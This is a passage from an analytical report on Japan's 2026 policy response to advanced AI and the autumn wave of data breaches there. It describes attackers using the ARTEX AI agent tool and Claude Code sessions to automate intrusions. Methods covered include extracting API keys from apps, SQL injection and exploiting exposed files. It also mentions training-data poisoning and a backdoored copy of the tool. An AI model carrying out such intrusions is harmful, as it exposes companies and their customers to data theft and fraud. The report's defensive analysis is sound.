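| Finding and fixing flaws | Provide technical support through the AI Safety Institute | Cabinet Office, AI Safety Institute, NCO |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Promote new technology | Cabinet Office, communications ministry, METI |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Use advanced AI to respond better to attacks | Defense Ministry |
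| Protecting infrastructure and government | Issue warnings to critical infrastructure operators | NCO |
| Protecting infrastructure and government | Act first in finance, then extend the work to other sectors | NCO and the ministries responsible for each sector |
| Protecting infrastructure and government | Support training | METI and relevant ministries |
| Protecting infrastructure and government | Secure government information systems | Digital Agency and relevant ministries |

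The party had a tenth task, securing local government systems, which the official outline does not list separately. The rest overlaps so much that the party and government were probably working from shared drafts, and it is hard to say which side wrote the ideas down first.

Officials asked software vendors to use advanced AI to remove flaws before releasing a product. For products already on sale, vendors were to look for remaining flaws, write patches early and deliver them quickly. Government agencies were to review how they manage patches, and would face audits of their basic security, including by the NCO. Infrastructure operators received a longer set of requests in a separate warning.

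The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the Japanese government's center for evaluating AI safety. In the official outline its only task is "technical support", but the LDP's annex lists more specific tasks: evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones available), writing and distributing safety guidelines, and cooperating with similar institutes abroad. The party also wanted to strengthen the institute and have it work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data.

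All of these tasks are advisory, and evaluating a model requires access to it. Japan was still waiting for access to Mythos Preview when the government announced the package, so officials drafting the warning to operators relied on an evaluation of the model by Britain's AI Security Institute.

### The joint warning of May 18

Nine government bodies signed the National Cybersecurity Office's warning, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026). They addressed it to critical infrastructure operators and their industry associations, local governments, core infrastructure operators and defense companies.

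The agencies began by asking company leaders to treat cybersecurity as a necessary investment. They asked executives to decide how to handle the risks, provide money and staff, check that the work gets done and deal with problems. They wanted executives involved because installing a patch can mean interrupting a service, and the technical staff of a railway or a power company may not be able to make that decision alone. The agencies recommended setting up a procedure for these decisions in advance and discussing it with the industry association and the responsible ministry.

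The agencies then asked operators to do the basics properly by keeping track of their equipment, controlling who can log in, keeping backups, monitoring their systems, planning for recovery and managing risks from suppliers. The British evaluation had stressed regular updates, strong access controls and good logs even against Mythos. The Japanese agencies also took advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA on isolation, which means being able to cut a system's outside connections and still deliver the essential service.

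A third group of requests concerned patches. Operators were to recheck known flaws they had not yet repaired, look actively for news of others, assess each one quickly and act on it. Because they might face many flaws at once, they were to start with those that would do the most harm or that attackers were most likely to use.

The agencies only recommended the more advanced measures, including zero trust and the use of AI for defense. They also recommended threat hunting, in which specialists assume that an intruder may already be inside and search for traces that ordinary security tools miss. They advised anyone using AI for this work to make sure that it did not leak data or let outsiders use the data for training.

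Little of this advice was new. In *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる*, an account of the stir that Mythos caused among large Japanese companies, Sakamoto (2026) likewise argues that companies need a new mindset and more speed, but that the essential defenses remain the same. The advice was sound, because an unrepaired flaw or a weak login is dangerous whether or not the attacker uses AI. But a three-page notice was unlikely to get an operator to catch up after years of neglecting the basics.

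The agencies had no new powers to enforce these requests. They asked operators to report incidents and warning signs to the NCO through their ministries, more than four months before reporting became compulsory for core operators. They also promised to check how far operators had carried out the basic measures.

The ministries passed the warning on in their own words. On May 28 the transport ministry presented a simplified version with examples of each basic measure. It also cautioned that a network without an internet connection is not necessarily safe. The financial regulator went further than a general notice. On May 22 it urged institutions to treat the arrival of Mythos as a management issue for the whole company, according to The Nation's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026).

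### The July 31 meeting

The Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, which Takaichi chairs, adopted longer-term rules on July 31. *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定* (2026), by the lawyers Shimizu and Ishikawa, explains the four main documents. The headquarters also adopted budget priorities for cybersecurity, according to MLex's *Japan adopts threat-hunting policy, cybersecurity priorities* (2026).

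The most important document for companies was a set of unified security standards for critical infrastructure. Until then, requirements had differed by sector. The government's action plan listed the sectors it covered but did not name the companies, so officials could not easily check whether protection was improving. The plan also did not cover some core infrastructure operators.

The new standards cover sixteen sectors, including power, water, hospitals, chemicals, credit cards and the post, but they apply mainly to government bodies. Each ministry must work the common requirements into the safety standards for its sector, which operators then follow. About once a year, the ministries and the NCO will write a plan in which each ministry identifies the operators it covers. Shimizu and Ishikawa expect the ministries to list the operators by name.

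The required content resembles the May warning, with more detail on management, audits and suppliers. Because no operator can block every attack, it also calls for operators to limit the damage and recover. Sector standards must take account of faster and larger attacks using AI.

The headquarters revised the action plan to fit these standards. It also approved *Cybersecurity 2026*, which combines a report on the past year with a plan for the current one. Project YATA-Shield is one of its two priorities, and it promises a major expansion of AISI. The other priority is cybersecurity for the growth strategy, including a scheme to assess supply-chain security, certification for internet-connected devices and shared help for small businesses.

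The remaining document was a basic policy on threat hunting. The government will offer training, practice and analysis of attackers' methods to public bodies and to critical and core infrastructure operators. Other companies can qualify if a leak of their information could seriously harm Japan.

Takaichi gave her ministers three instructions, which the Prime Minister's Office published:

- Strengthen the response to advanced AI, under Matsumoto's lead, both inside the government and in how infrastructure operators deal with vulnerabilities.
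- Speed up preparations for the powers that would start on October 1.
- Make society as a whole more resilient, since Japan could not enjoy the returns on investment in its seventeen strategic growth fields without better security.

She also warned that attacks would not wait until Japan was ready.

### What was in place by the end of September

By then the government had issued its warnings, the finance group existed, and government staff and some banks could use Mythos Preview. This was real progress in under six months, since in April Japan had neither access to the model nor a common plan.

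It is much harder to tell how many flaws anyone had fixed. Katayama said on June 2 that access did not mean the testing had started. Ministers heard a progress report on Project YATA-Shield on July 31, but Takaichi gave no details in her published remarks. Access to a model also does not include information about the flaws its developer has already found in other companies' products. In November Japan was still trying to get that information early, as the iTnews headline *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* indicates.

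Other preparations were unfinished. In early September, Shimizu and Ishikawa expected the unified standards to take effect in October, after a public consultation. The ministries would then have to revise their sector standards and identify the operators. The government had promised from the start to extend the work in finance to other sectors, but by June it had not said whether any company in those sectors could use Mythos.

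The measures also offered only general encouragement to a large part of the economy. Officials had chosen whom to warn directly in May by how essential their services were, so the warning went to power companies, banks and local governments but not to clothing retailers or breweries, even those holding personal data on millions of customers. The threat-hunting policy could include a few such companies, but the test was harm to the country, and most leaks of customer data would probably not meet it.

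These companies could still benefit indirectly, because better patches would help them too and infrastructure operators could demand better security from their suppliers. The supply-chain scheme and the shared help for small businesses were closer to what the rest of the economy needed, but they were still plans in the July documents. Shimizu and Ishikawa advised companies outside the critical sectors to follow the government's policy and improve their own security.

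## The autumn 2026 attacks and the evidence that AI was used

Many of the attackers in autumn 2026 targeted websites and apps and stole customer records from them. The NCO described the usual sequence in a document of October 26, which ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026) summarizes. The attackers survey Japanese web systems on a large scale. When they find a way into one, they enter the web server, look for its database and quickly copy the personal data.

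The NCO also reported that leaks, including those of a million records or more, had risen sharply in 2026. They had spread from information and communications companies to other industries, and from online shops to other kinds of website. Cases involving web systems jumped in October, and ransomware attacks remained frequent. Many of the victims were probably companies that the government's spring and summer preparations had reached only indirectly.

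### The main incidents

By October 23, the railway company JR East had reported the loss of 1.67 million email addresses, according to *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026). The car rental company Times Car had lost many scans of customers' driving licences. The cloud provider IDC Frontier had reported a ransomware attack, which press reports linked to data leaks at hundreds of businesses.

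Railways are one of the fifteen core sectors, but a stolen mailing list doesn't necessarily involve the important computers that the 2025 law covers. Car rental is outside those sectors, even though the Times Car leak was arguably the more dangerous of the two for customers. People in Japan commonly use a driving licence to prove who they are. News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise* explains that a criminal with a copy may be able to borrow from a consumer finance company in the victim's name. Japan's financial regulator warned banks against accepting licences from people opening new accounts. Martins links this warning to a Reuters report that hackers had used AI against nine banks, but that report was about South Korea.

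Stolen records also become more useful when criminals combine them. They may be able to link a name and email address from one company to a card number from another, and AI makes such links easier to find in large amounts of data. In September, people with hotel reservations received fraudulent emails telling them to re-enter their card numbers or pay urgently. The emails quoted their booking details, which gave them little reason to doubt the request.

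In the attack on GMO Internet Group, intruders broke into a service that gives customers a virtual desktop on the group's servers and used some customers' foreign-exchange trading accounts, according to Kuramae and Ito (2026), in *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く(中)】｢約80億円要求｣GMOへの攻撃*, an interview with Masaaki Taira of the LDP cyber headquarters. A hacker demanded $50 million, or about 8 billion yen, by October 21. GMO's founder and chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, described the demand in a statement dated October 25, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*, an AFP report. The sum was not far short of the 10 billion yen in the government's entire emergency package, which came later.

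GMO asked the government to use active cyber defense. Taira replied in the interview that the case first had to be classified as a crime or a matter of national security, because active cyber defense basically belongs to national security. He admitted that the boundary was blurring, and gave the example of the 2023 ransomware attack that stopped container movements at the port of Nagoya for about three days. A group of Russian hackers is thought to have carried it out, and it would become a security matter if a state was behind them. He advised companies in GMO's position to go to the police first and then share what they know with the NCO.

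The law is somewhat broader than Taira's answer suggests, because the police power to disable attackers' servers also covers serious harm to property. But using that power would not undo trades the intruders had already made.

### The counts

News reports in October gave very different figures for the number of attacks. Martins' article reported "over 100 cyber attacks", based on a count by Macnica, a Japanese IT company that also sells security products. AFP wrote of "dozens" of businesses. The largest widely used figure, 607 incidents, comes from the security company Trend Micro and appears in *Deep Research*, a page from its business security division, TrendAI. *サイト改ざんの報告、7〜9月は603件で前期の3倍超* (Akinai, 2026) reports a much larger total from JPCERT/CC, a Japanese center that receives reports of computer security incidents and helps coordinate the response.

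| Figure | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 | Financial Times | Companies that attacks had disrupted, as reported by October 23 |
| "Dozens" | AFP | Businesses that had reported intrusions and possible leaks in the weeks before October 26 |
| 25 | Macnica | Publicly disclosed leaks caused by cyberattacks, October 1 to 9 |
| 119 | Macnica | Cyberattacks from the start of 2026 to October 6 |
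| 607 | Trend Micro | Security incidents that organizations in Japan disclosed from January to September 2026 |
| 12,932 | JPCERT/CC | Incident reports it received from July to September 2026 |

The figure of "over 100" attacks covers more than nine months, not just the autumn wave. Macnica dated 68 percent of the 119 attacks, or about 81, to July or later. It had counted 86 in all of 2025 and 62 in 2024, so the monthly rate in 2026 was about 80 percent higher than in 2025.

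Trend Micro's figures show a smaller increase, of a little over a third. It counted 594 incidents in all of 2025, or about 50 a month, against 67 a month in the first nine months of 2026. The company based its tally on reports available on October 9 and said it might revise the number, according to EconoTimes' *Japan's LDP Proposes New Prime Minister's Office-Led Cyber Response Headquarters* (2026). The tally also stops at the end of September, before the October jump that the NCO described.

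Trend Micro sells security products and presents the figure alongside advice on which defenses to review, so it gains if customers are worried. That is a reason to be careful with its interpretation, but less so with the number, which others can check against public disclosures. The gap between 607 and 119 probably reflects what the two companies chose to count. Trend Micro includes disclosed security incidents in general, but it says the study by Macnica and two other firms covers intrusions into web systems.

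All of the counts based on disclosure are also weakened by the fact that companies often announce an intrusion long after it happened. The security researcher Toshio Nawa said on October 6, in an interview for Tabuchi (2026), *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”*, that some of the reports since September concerned older intrusions that investigators had only just uncovered, and that others added to earlier announcements. One break-in at a contractor or shared service can also lead several companies to announce a leak, as seems to have happened with IDC Frontier. Nawa therefore warned against looking for a single reason why attacks had surged in September.

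The JPCERT/CC figures do not depend on public announcements, and they suggest a change in targets more than a general surge. Its total for July to September was 8 percent lower than in the previous quarter, but reports of website tampering rose from 181 to 603. In some cases, attackers planted code on the checkout pages of Japanese online shops, apparently to steal card details. This agrees with the NCO's and Macnica's accounts of a growing problem with web systems. The figures end on September 30, so they do not cover October.

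### The report on ARTEX

On October 19, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, a security company in the GMO group, published the main evidence connecting attacks in Japan with attacks in South Korea. Its blog post, *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026; roughly, "AI confirmed as the source of many of the recent intrusions"), concerns ARTEX, a Chinese-developed AI system for penetration testing. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. ARTEX uses AI agents to automate much of this work, and someone without permission can use it for a real attack.

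The post builds on research by the American company CrowdStrike, whose *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on October 7, describes servers that an attacker had used against South Korean financial institutions. The intrusions took place between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. Customers' personal data and card information leaked, and some systems went down.

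The South Korean evidence is strong because the attacker left folders on the servers open to anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which draws on reporting by BleepingComputer, analysts found ARTEX configuration files in them, along with session records and memory files from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The folders also held records of the attacker's activities, and the targets in those records overlapped with the institutions already known to have been breached, so the analysts could link the servers to the breaches with high confidence.

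ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) and other press accounts also reported that the attacker used Claude. The use of Claude Code does not establish this, because Claude Code can run on models from companies other than Anthropic. CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used models from Zhipu AI and xAI for additional Claude Code sessions, and Bot Mutiny notes that it is unclear which model ran the others.

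GMO analysts investigating intrusions at Japanese companies wrote on October 14 that AI was probably involved, based on logs left on the victims' systems. They then examined a server that attacks had come from and confirmed that the attacker had used ARTEX on it. Attacks from the server had targeted about 20 Japanese companies and, as far as GMO could see, almost no one outside Japan. Nine of these companies ran websites in the same line of business.

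The analysts inferred that the attackers chose a country and an industry for each campaign and set up a separate server for it. They looked for other servers that fit this pattern and found six more that used AI and were aimed mainly at Japanese companies. One was aimed mainly at insurance and finance, another at education, gifts and printing, and others at online shops, retailers, logistics companies and businesses that deal in loyalty points or digital gifts.

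Eight of the targeted companies had announced data leaks in September or October. GMO concluded that the same group had caused several of the leaks and gave its information to law enforcement.

ARTEX's presence on the original server and the lists of targets were observed directly, but the evidence for a single group is weaker. An attacker may list a company without breaking into it, and a different intruder may have caused the leak that the company announced. Different groups can also use the same tool and choose the same kinds of victim. The overlap of eight companies makes a connection likely, but GMO did not publish evidence from each company that would prove or disprove it.

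The evidence for a link to the South Korean attacks is weaker still. GMO wrote that attackers were presumably using the same methods in both countries, since ARTEX appeared in both and each campaign focused on a country and an industry. This suggests that the attackers shared a tool and perhaps a way of working, but it does not establish that one person or group attacked both countries.

The blog post's title also goes further than its contents. Eight companies are an important part of the wave, but AFP was already reporting dozens. GMO's security company had commercial and personal reasons to take an interest, because it sells testing and incident response and its parent was a victim. AFP mentioned ARTEX and the extortion of GMO in the same report but offered no evidence that the extortionist used the tool.

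ARTEX's developer has said that it designed the tool to help organizations strengthen their defenses. The developer withdrew it on October 8, the day after CrowdStrike's report, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). But attackers already had it, and the FBI warned in November that people were still using copies and a paid edition. One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in that could let a stranger control the computer of anyone who ran the copy.

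Japan's NCO said a week after GMO's post that attackers had very probably used AI to study and break into their targets. Takaichi said the same day Japan would join international efforts to identify the attackers. South Korea's president had already said on October 6, before CrowdStrike published its findings, that AI appeared to have played a part in the bank attacks.

### How much the attackers relied on AI

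Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), published on October 23, also found attackers using AI against Japanese organizations. It analyzed three sets of servers that held attackers' tools, target lists, results and command histories. On one, an AI agent system handled the whole process of an attack. On another, a person directed the work and used AI to help with planning and building tools. On the third, Trend Micro found only limited signs of AI, in how the attacker had written the tools.

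Headline writers could call all three "AI attacks", although the last attacker used AI much as an ordinary programmer does. Three examples are also too few to show how common each type is. But Trend Micro and GMO each found evidence of AI use on attackers' own servers, which makes it hard to argue that AI played no part in the attacks on Japan.

Other statements are based on weaker evidence. Yutaka Sejiyama, who studies leaks at Macnica, said there was no doubt that attackers were using AI extensively, "judging from the circumstances". He meant mainly the rapid rise in disclosed leaks, which could also have other causes. He thought the attackers were probably using open models, which they could modify for their own purposes. The South Korean case partly supports him, because DeepSeek's models are usually open. But CrowdStrike's analysts thought the attacker had probably reached the model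 through a reseller's online service, which does not require the skill to modify a model.

The NCO's judgment carries more weight because the ministries were sending it information about individual cases. But it is a judgment of probability about the attacks as a group, so a company that suffered a leak in October cannot conclude from it that AI was responsible. The government's October warnings and the LDP's forecast of AI saturation attacks were about future risks, so they are not evidence about the intrusions that had already happened.

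There is also a good deal of evidence for older causes. Trend Micro found that attackers still got in through faulty settings and outdated systems exposed to the internet, as they had for years. JPCERT/CC dealt with a leak of login details for a widely used brand of network security device. Any that still worked would let an attacker in without needing AI to find a flaw. More than 10,000 of the entries related to Japan, and JPCERT/CC contacted the affected organizations individually.

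The specialists whom Tabuchi interviewed between October 6 and 9, before GMO's report on ARTEX, disagreed about how much AI mattered:

- Takayuki Sugiura thought that AI agents had become better at breaking into systems than ordinary security engineers.
- Motoki Nishio said that login details for nearly all the victim companies had gone on sale shortly before the attacks.
- Hiroshi Kawaguchi pointed out that the flaws and faulty settings had been there for months or years.
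- Sen Ueno warned that blaming AI for the damage in Japan draws attention away from the real causes.

Sugiura and Kawaguchi can both be right. A small online shop with an old security flaw may have been safe for years because no skilled attacker thought it worth the time. An automated system can check hundreds of such shops with little effort, which would explain why attackers reached so many modest targets at once. Nishio's claim is harder to reconcile with theirs. If attackers bought logins for nearly every victim, the market in stolen passwords would explain much of the wave, and AI would mainly have helped them use the passwords faster. The large leak of device logins makes his account plausible, but neither the leak nor the interview shows how the intruders entered each company.

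The timing also suggests that ARTEX explains only some of the attacks. Macnica's figures had been rising since July, while the South Korean campaign that made ARTEX known began in late September. Attackers may have used ARTEX or a similar tool earlier without anyone noticing. But ARTEX cannot explain intrusions from before it was available, and some of the leaks that companies announced in autumn had happened earlier.

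AI therefore probably helped some attackers significantly, and at least one had automated the entire process. By early December, nobody had shown what share of the leaks would have happened without AI. Whatever the share, the companies needed largely the same repairs. They had to fix old flaws, change leaked passwords and, as Nawa advised, deal with data left in systems they no longer used.

### Who was responsible

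The most specific lead concerned South Korea. CrowdStrike's analysts found personal details in the attacker's AI files that pointed to a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) described this person as the likely suspect. But Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, stressed that the company could not confirm the link, and CrowdStrike's own title refers to an "unknown threat actor". Such details can belong to someone whose account or identity the attacker used.

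The attacker's motive was unclear as well. Bot Mutiny reports that the records showed no specific plan to make money from the stolen data. In Japan, at least the GMO case was plainly about money, and the gift and loyalty-point businesses on the target lists hold things thieves can spend or sell. This difference is another reason not to assume that the same people were behind the attacks in both countries.

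ARTEX itself is weak evidence of who used it. By early November researchers had found more than 1,400 ARTEX installations exposed on the internet, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. At least a tenth appeared alongside other malicious tools. Some of the rest may have belonged to legitimate testers, who the developer said were the tool's intended users.

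Several state-backed groups had also adopted it:

- The Chinese group Storm-0940 used ARTEX in a campaign against hundreds of organizations and gained high-level access to some of their systems, as Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, reported on October 23.
- Another group used it for espionage against several high-value targets, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on October 29.
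- Microsoft reported on November 25 that state hackers from China and North Korea were using it, as were criminals seeking money. The Chinese users included Salt Typhoon, the group that US agencies blame for breaking into at least nine telecom companies, Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, writes.

Greig adds that American newspapers had just reported that ARTEX was allegedly used against the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies. A Japanese investigator who finds ARTEX on a server could therefore be dealing with a Chinese or North Korean spy, a criminal from almost anywhere, or an individual who had downloaded a copy. The tool's Chinese origin does not show that the Chinese government ordered the attacks on Japan, though a state could still have been involved even if criminals also use ARTEX.

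News On Japan's account of the October leaks quotes a remark by the hacking group Qilin, which has called Japan one of the countries with the weakest computer security in the world. The remark is not a claim of responsibility, and ransomware groups like to advertise themselves. As far as is publicly known, the Japanese government had not named a person, group or state as responsible for the wave of attacks by early December, and a joint police investigation was still under way.

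## October 1 to 25: new powers take effect and the government issues warnings

On October 1 the police and the Self-Defense Forces gained the power to access and neutralize attackers' servers. Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara called this an extremely important step for Japan's ability to deal with cyberattacks, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026). A senior administration figure told the broadcaster that Japan could now strike first, and compared the new power to the ability to hit enemy bases.

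Companies kept announcing leaks. On October 5 the restaurant company Monogatari reported that about 10.8 million members' records had leaked through the app of its barbecue chain, Yakiniku King. Hayashi (2026) writes in *国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい事案受け注意喚起* that the secondhand retailer BookOff reported a leak of up to 6.4 million records on October 9. That week the news site INTERNET Watch also carried reports of a possible leak of 8.7 million records from the karaoke company Daiichi Kosho and of more than 14 million from the flight-booking site skyticket. Together the four leaks total as many as 40 million records, although some people probably appear in more than one.

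Prime Minister Takaichi acknowledged in the lower house on October 8 that the leaks were "making citizens anxious" and promised to analyze information promptly and alert a wide range of businesses. She did not outline specific countermeasures, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026), a Jiji Press report.

### The October alerts

The government issued most of its alerts within three days. The NCO later collected the main ones on a special page, *サイバー対応特設サイト*, which also links to advice desks at the police, METI and IPA. The Tokyo police published their own guides on October 21, as INTERNET Watch reported in *警視庁が個人情報漏えいに関する対策・啓発冊子を公開* (2026).

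| Date | Issued by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 7 | Personal Information Protection Commission | Responding to large leaks |
| October 8 | National Police Agency | Newsletter for businesses and the public |
| October 8 | JPCERT/CC | Attack methods seen in recent intrusions, and defenses against them |
| October 9 | NCO | Web systems, contractors and data management |
| October 9 | METI | Alert to companies, with a request for information |
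| October 9 | Financial Services Agency | Stronger security, and the handling of applications for accounts and other transactions |
| October 9 | Communications ministry | The NCO's advice, passed on |
| October 9 | IPA | Measures to take promptly |
| October 13 | NICT, the state research institute | Attackers who study Android apps to break into the servers behind them |
| October 21 | Tokyo police | Separate guides for residents and businesses on preventing harm from leaks |

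The NCO addressed companies that hold large amounts of personal data or sensitive information, including the retailers and restaurant chains that the May warning had left out. It told them to assume that any system open to the internet could be attacked at any time.

The alert contains about 50 measures, which ScanNetSecurity lists in *内閣官房国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい等の事案を踏まえた対応について発表* (2026). They fall into three groups:

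- **Web systems:** Companies should install patches promptly, stop using products that the maker no longer supports, and switch off systems they don't need. They should require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and close the accounts of people who have left.
- **Contractors:** Companies should check a contractor's security throughout the contract, not just when they sign it. The contract should require the contractor to report leaks. Companies should hand over as little data as possible and make sure the contractor deletes it when the work ends.
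- **Data:** Companies should know where they keep personal data, delete what they no longer need and encrypt the rest. They should also watch for anyone retrieving unusually large amounts.

The NCO also asked executives to treat security as a management issue and pay for the necessary staff and equipment. It wanted victims to quickly share technical details of the attack with the NCO and the ministry responsible for their industry. The communications ministry repeated the main points for its own sectors and mentioned measures to stop criminals from misusing leaked data, according to the entertainment news site Oricon News.

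The advice was sensible, but the 50 measures were not in order of priority, which made them hard for a small online shop to use. A company with one IT employee had to work out for itself what to do first. The NCO also worded its request mildly, asking companies to promptly consider the measures, which left them free to decide which, if any, to adopt.

JPCERT/CC's *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026) was probably more useful to technical staff because it described the attackers' methods. The attackers did not rely on one flaw shared by all the victims. Some scanned each target for a range of known flaws, or tried to take configuration and backup files that administrators had left accessible.

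Other attackers went through an API, the interface that lets an app exchange data with a company's server. They took apart a publicly available smartphone app to find the API's address and access key, then sent requests that a user could not make from the app's screen, such as one to change an account's privileges. JPCERT/CC also described attacks through a flaw in Metabase, a data-analysis tool that companies use internally.

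JPCERT/CC advised companies to counter these methods by limiting how many requests anyone can send in a short time, checking permissions on every part of an API, including parts not meant for the public, and making access keys expire. It also advised them to take staff-only tools off the public internet, because intruders had stolen data from systems whose owners never expected outsiders to reach them.

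The center admitted that its information was limited and fragmentary because organizations were sharing too few technical details. This gave the NCO and METI a good reason to ask victims for information. But victims outside the core sectors could decline, and a company dealing with angry customers and a criminal investigation may not want to describe its own mistakes to a ministry.

Furukawa, the cybersecurity and digital minister, also had advice for the public, telling reporters that week that "everyone must become vigilant about protecting your own information yourself," according to the Associated Press. Customers who change their passwords and watch for fraudulent emails still cannot secure a car rental company's server that holds scans of their driving licences.

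### "Can only ask"

Jiji Press wrote that the government was "struggling" to respond and at that point seemed able only to collect and share information and recommend basic measures, such as avoiding easily guessed passwords. It said the October 9 alerts listed only conventional measures. The NCO was also giving companies information about vulnerabilities in certain devices through a public-private council, but took no further action.

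Officials largely agreed with this assessment. One admitted that the government "can only ask" companies to take countermeasures. A senior official said that "the attacker side has an overwhelming advantage" and that new attack tools were appearing faster and faster. Another defended the alerts as "the quickest way" to respond.

The first remark is roughly correct in law. The government had no general power to make a restaurant chain install a patch. The Personal Information Protection Commission could issue orders on data protection, but its step-by-step procedure was too slow to reach thousands of companies in a week.

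The timing, at least, also supports the defense of the alerts. The NCO published its alert the day after Takaichi's promise, whereas the government took almost two and a half years to get from the 2022 strategy to the 2025 law. But the ministries still had to pass the instructions on to companies, and each company then had to find the staff and money to act. None of the officials Jiji quoted explained how the government would find out which companies had done so.

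Jiji's complaint about conventional measures is less convincing, because these are the right answer to the known flaws, exposed files and badly protected APIs that attackers were using. The weakness in the government's response was that it had given much the same advice in May, to organizations that generally had larger security budgets, and had no quick way to make anyone follow it.

The same day, the LDP's cyber headquarters was already discussing new countermeasures.

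### Why the new powers did little for these victims

Some of the attacks took place before the new powers took effect on October 1. Until then, the police had no power under the new law to disable the servers involved, even if they knew where they were. JPCERT/CC published internet addresses that it said attackers had used in August and September, and the attack on Times Car also took place in September. But the law's start date does not explain the leaks from intrusions in October, and the NCO recorded a jump in cases involving web systems that month.

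**Many victims were not core infrastructure operators.** Restaurants, karaoke, secondhand goods and car rental are outside the fifteen sectors, so companies in those businesses had no duty under the 2025 law to register equipment or report intrusions. Some other victims, such as JR East and the brokerage Daiwa Securities, may have been covered, depending on which computers the attackers reached.

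Designation may not have helped much either. JPCERT/CC published a warning about the Metabase flaw on August 14, and attackers exploited the flaw from early August to early September. A complete equipment register might have got the warning to the right people sooner, if it included Metabase. But registration began only on October 1, and incident reports would have come after the break-in.

The police could also act on behalf of a company regardless of its status, because their power covers serious harm to anyone's property. So the victims' status helps explain why the government knew so little about the attacks, but not why it failed to stop them.

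**The rules on communications information were not in force.** With that information, analysts who knew of one attacking server abroad could have looked for its other targets in Japan and warned them. This was probably the most important thing the government lacked.

Even so, the data would have had gaps. The law excludes domestic traffic, and in the API attacks, the attacker's requests can look much like those of a real app. Apps also normally encrypt their traffic, so a carrier might see the addresses but not the commands.

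The American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future judged with moderate confidence in *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) that the main practical difficulty is connecting clues from different victims fast enough to recognize a campaign and warn others. In October, private companies did much of this work. Macnica published a list of suspicious addresses, and GMO's security company traced attacks to the servers they came from.

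**Officers need to know which server to disable.** In *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性*, the security company Cyber Security Cloud (2026) compared Macnica's list with its own records and found that what appeared to be a single attacker had sent more than 1,200 requests from 326 addresses in about 40 minutes. That averages fewer than four requests per address and a new address about every seven seconds. The attacker tried to get past the login page with SQL injection, entering database commands where the site expects ordinary text. The attacker also logged in with a normal account and looked for ways to steal other users' loyalty points.

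Blocking or disabling those addresses one at a time would have been almost useless, because they were probably relays hiding the attacker's real server. Some may have belonged to innocent people. JPCERT/CC similarly warned that the addresses on its own list might since have passed to legitimate users.

But investigators could sometimes find the real servers. By October 19, GMO's analysts had found seven and given information about them to law enforcement. The police therefore had possible targets if the servers were still running and the legal conditions were met. So the lack of identified servers explains the first weeks of October better than the last ones.

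Disabling a server does not recover stolen data, which could already be on several other machines or on sale by the time a company noticed the intrusion. Neutralization can still protect the attacker's next target. This was a real possibility with GMO's seven servers, since the attackers had targeted more companies than had announced leaks. The protection might not have lasted long, because an attacker with a copy of ARTEX could set up a new server.

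The American operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, is a better fit for this kind of power. The technology blogger Jxck (2026) gives it as an example in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*. The group had infected ordinary users' old routers and used them as a network for attacking others, reportedly to prepare for disabling American infrastructure in a conflict over Taiwan. In an operation made public in 2024, the US government entered the routers remotely and deleted the malicious software. Because the attackers had planned for the long term, officials had time to remove the threat before it did its worst damage. They would have much less time to stop someone who copies a restaurant's customer list and leaves.

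### Whether officers used the power

It is hard to know whether the police or the Self-Defense Forces disabled any servers in response to these attacks. Jiji Press wrote in mid-October that the concrete effects of active cyber defense were not yet clear. Jxck wrote on November 18 that the government does not announce the operations and that companies have no procedure for requesting one. GMO therefore had no formal way to request active cyber defense when it publicly appealed for it, although it could still give the police evidence.

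Secrecy is useful because an attacker who learns how officers got into one server can protect the next. But it also means the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nothing happened. The figures in the oversight commission's annual outline to the Diet should eventually show whether officers used the power in this period, though probably not against whom.

### The case for blaming basic security

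Some specialists thought the companies' own failures mattered more than anything the government did. They considered the debate about new powers mostly irrelevant, because a company that leaves an old flaw unfixed will eventually lose its data.

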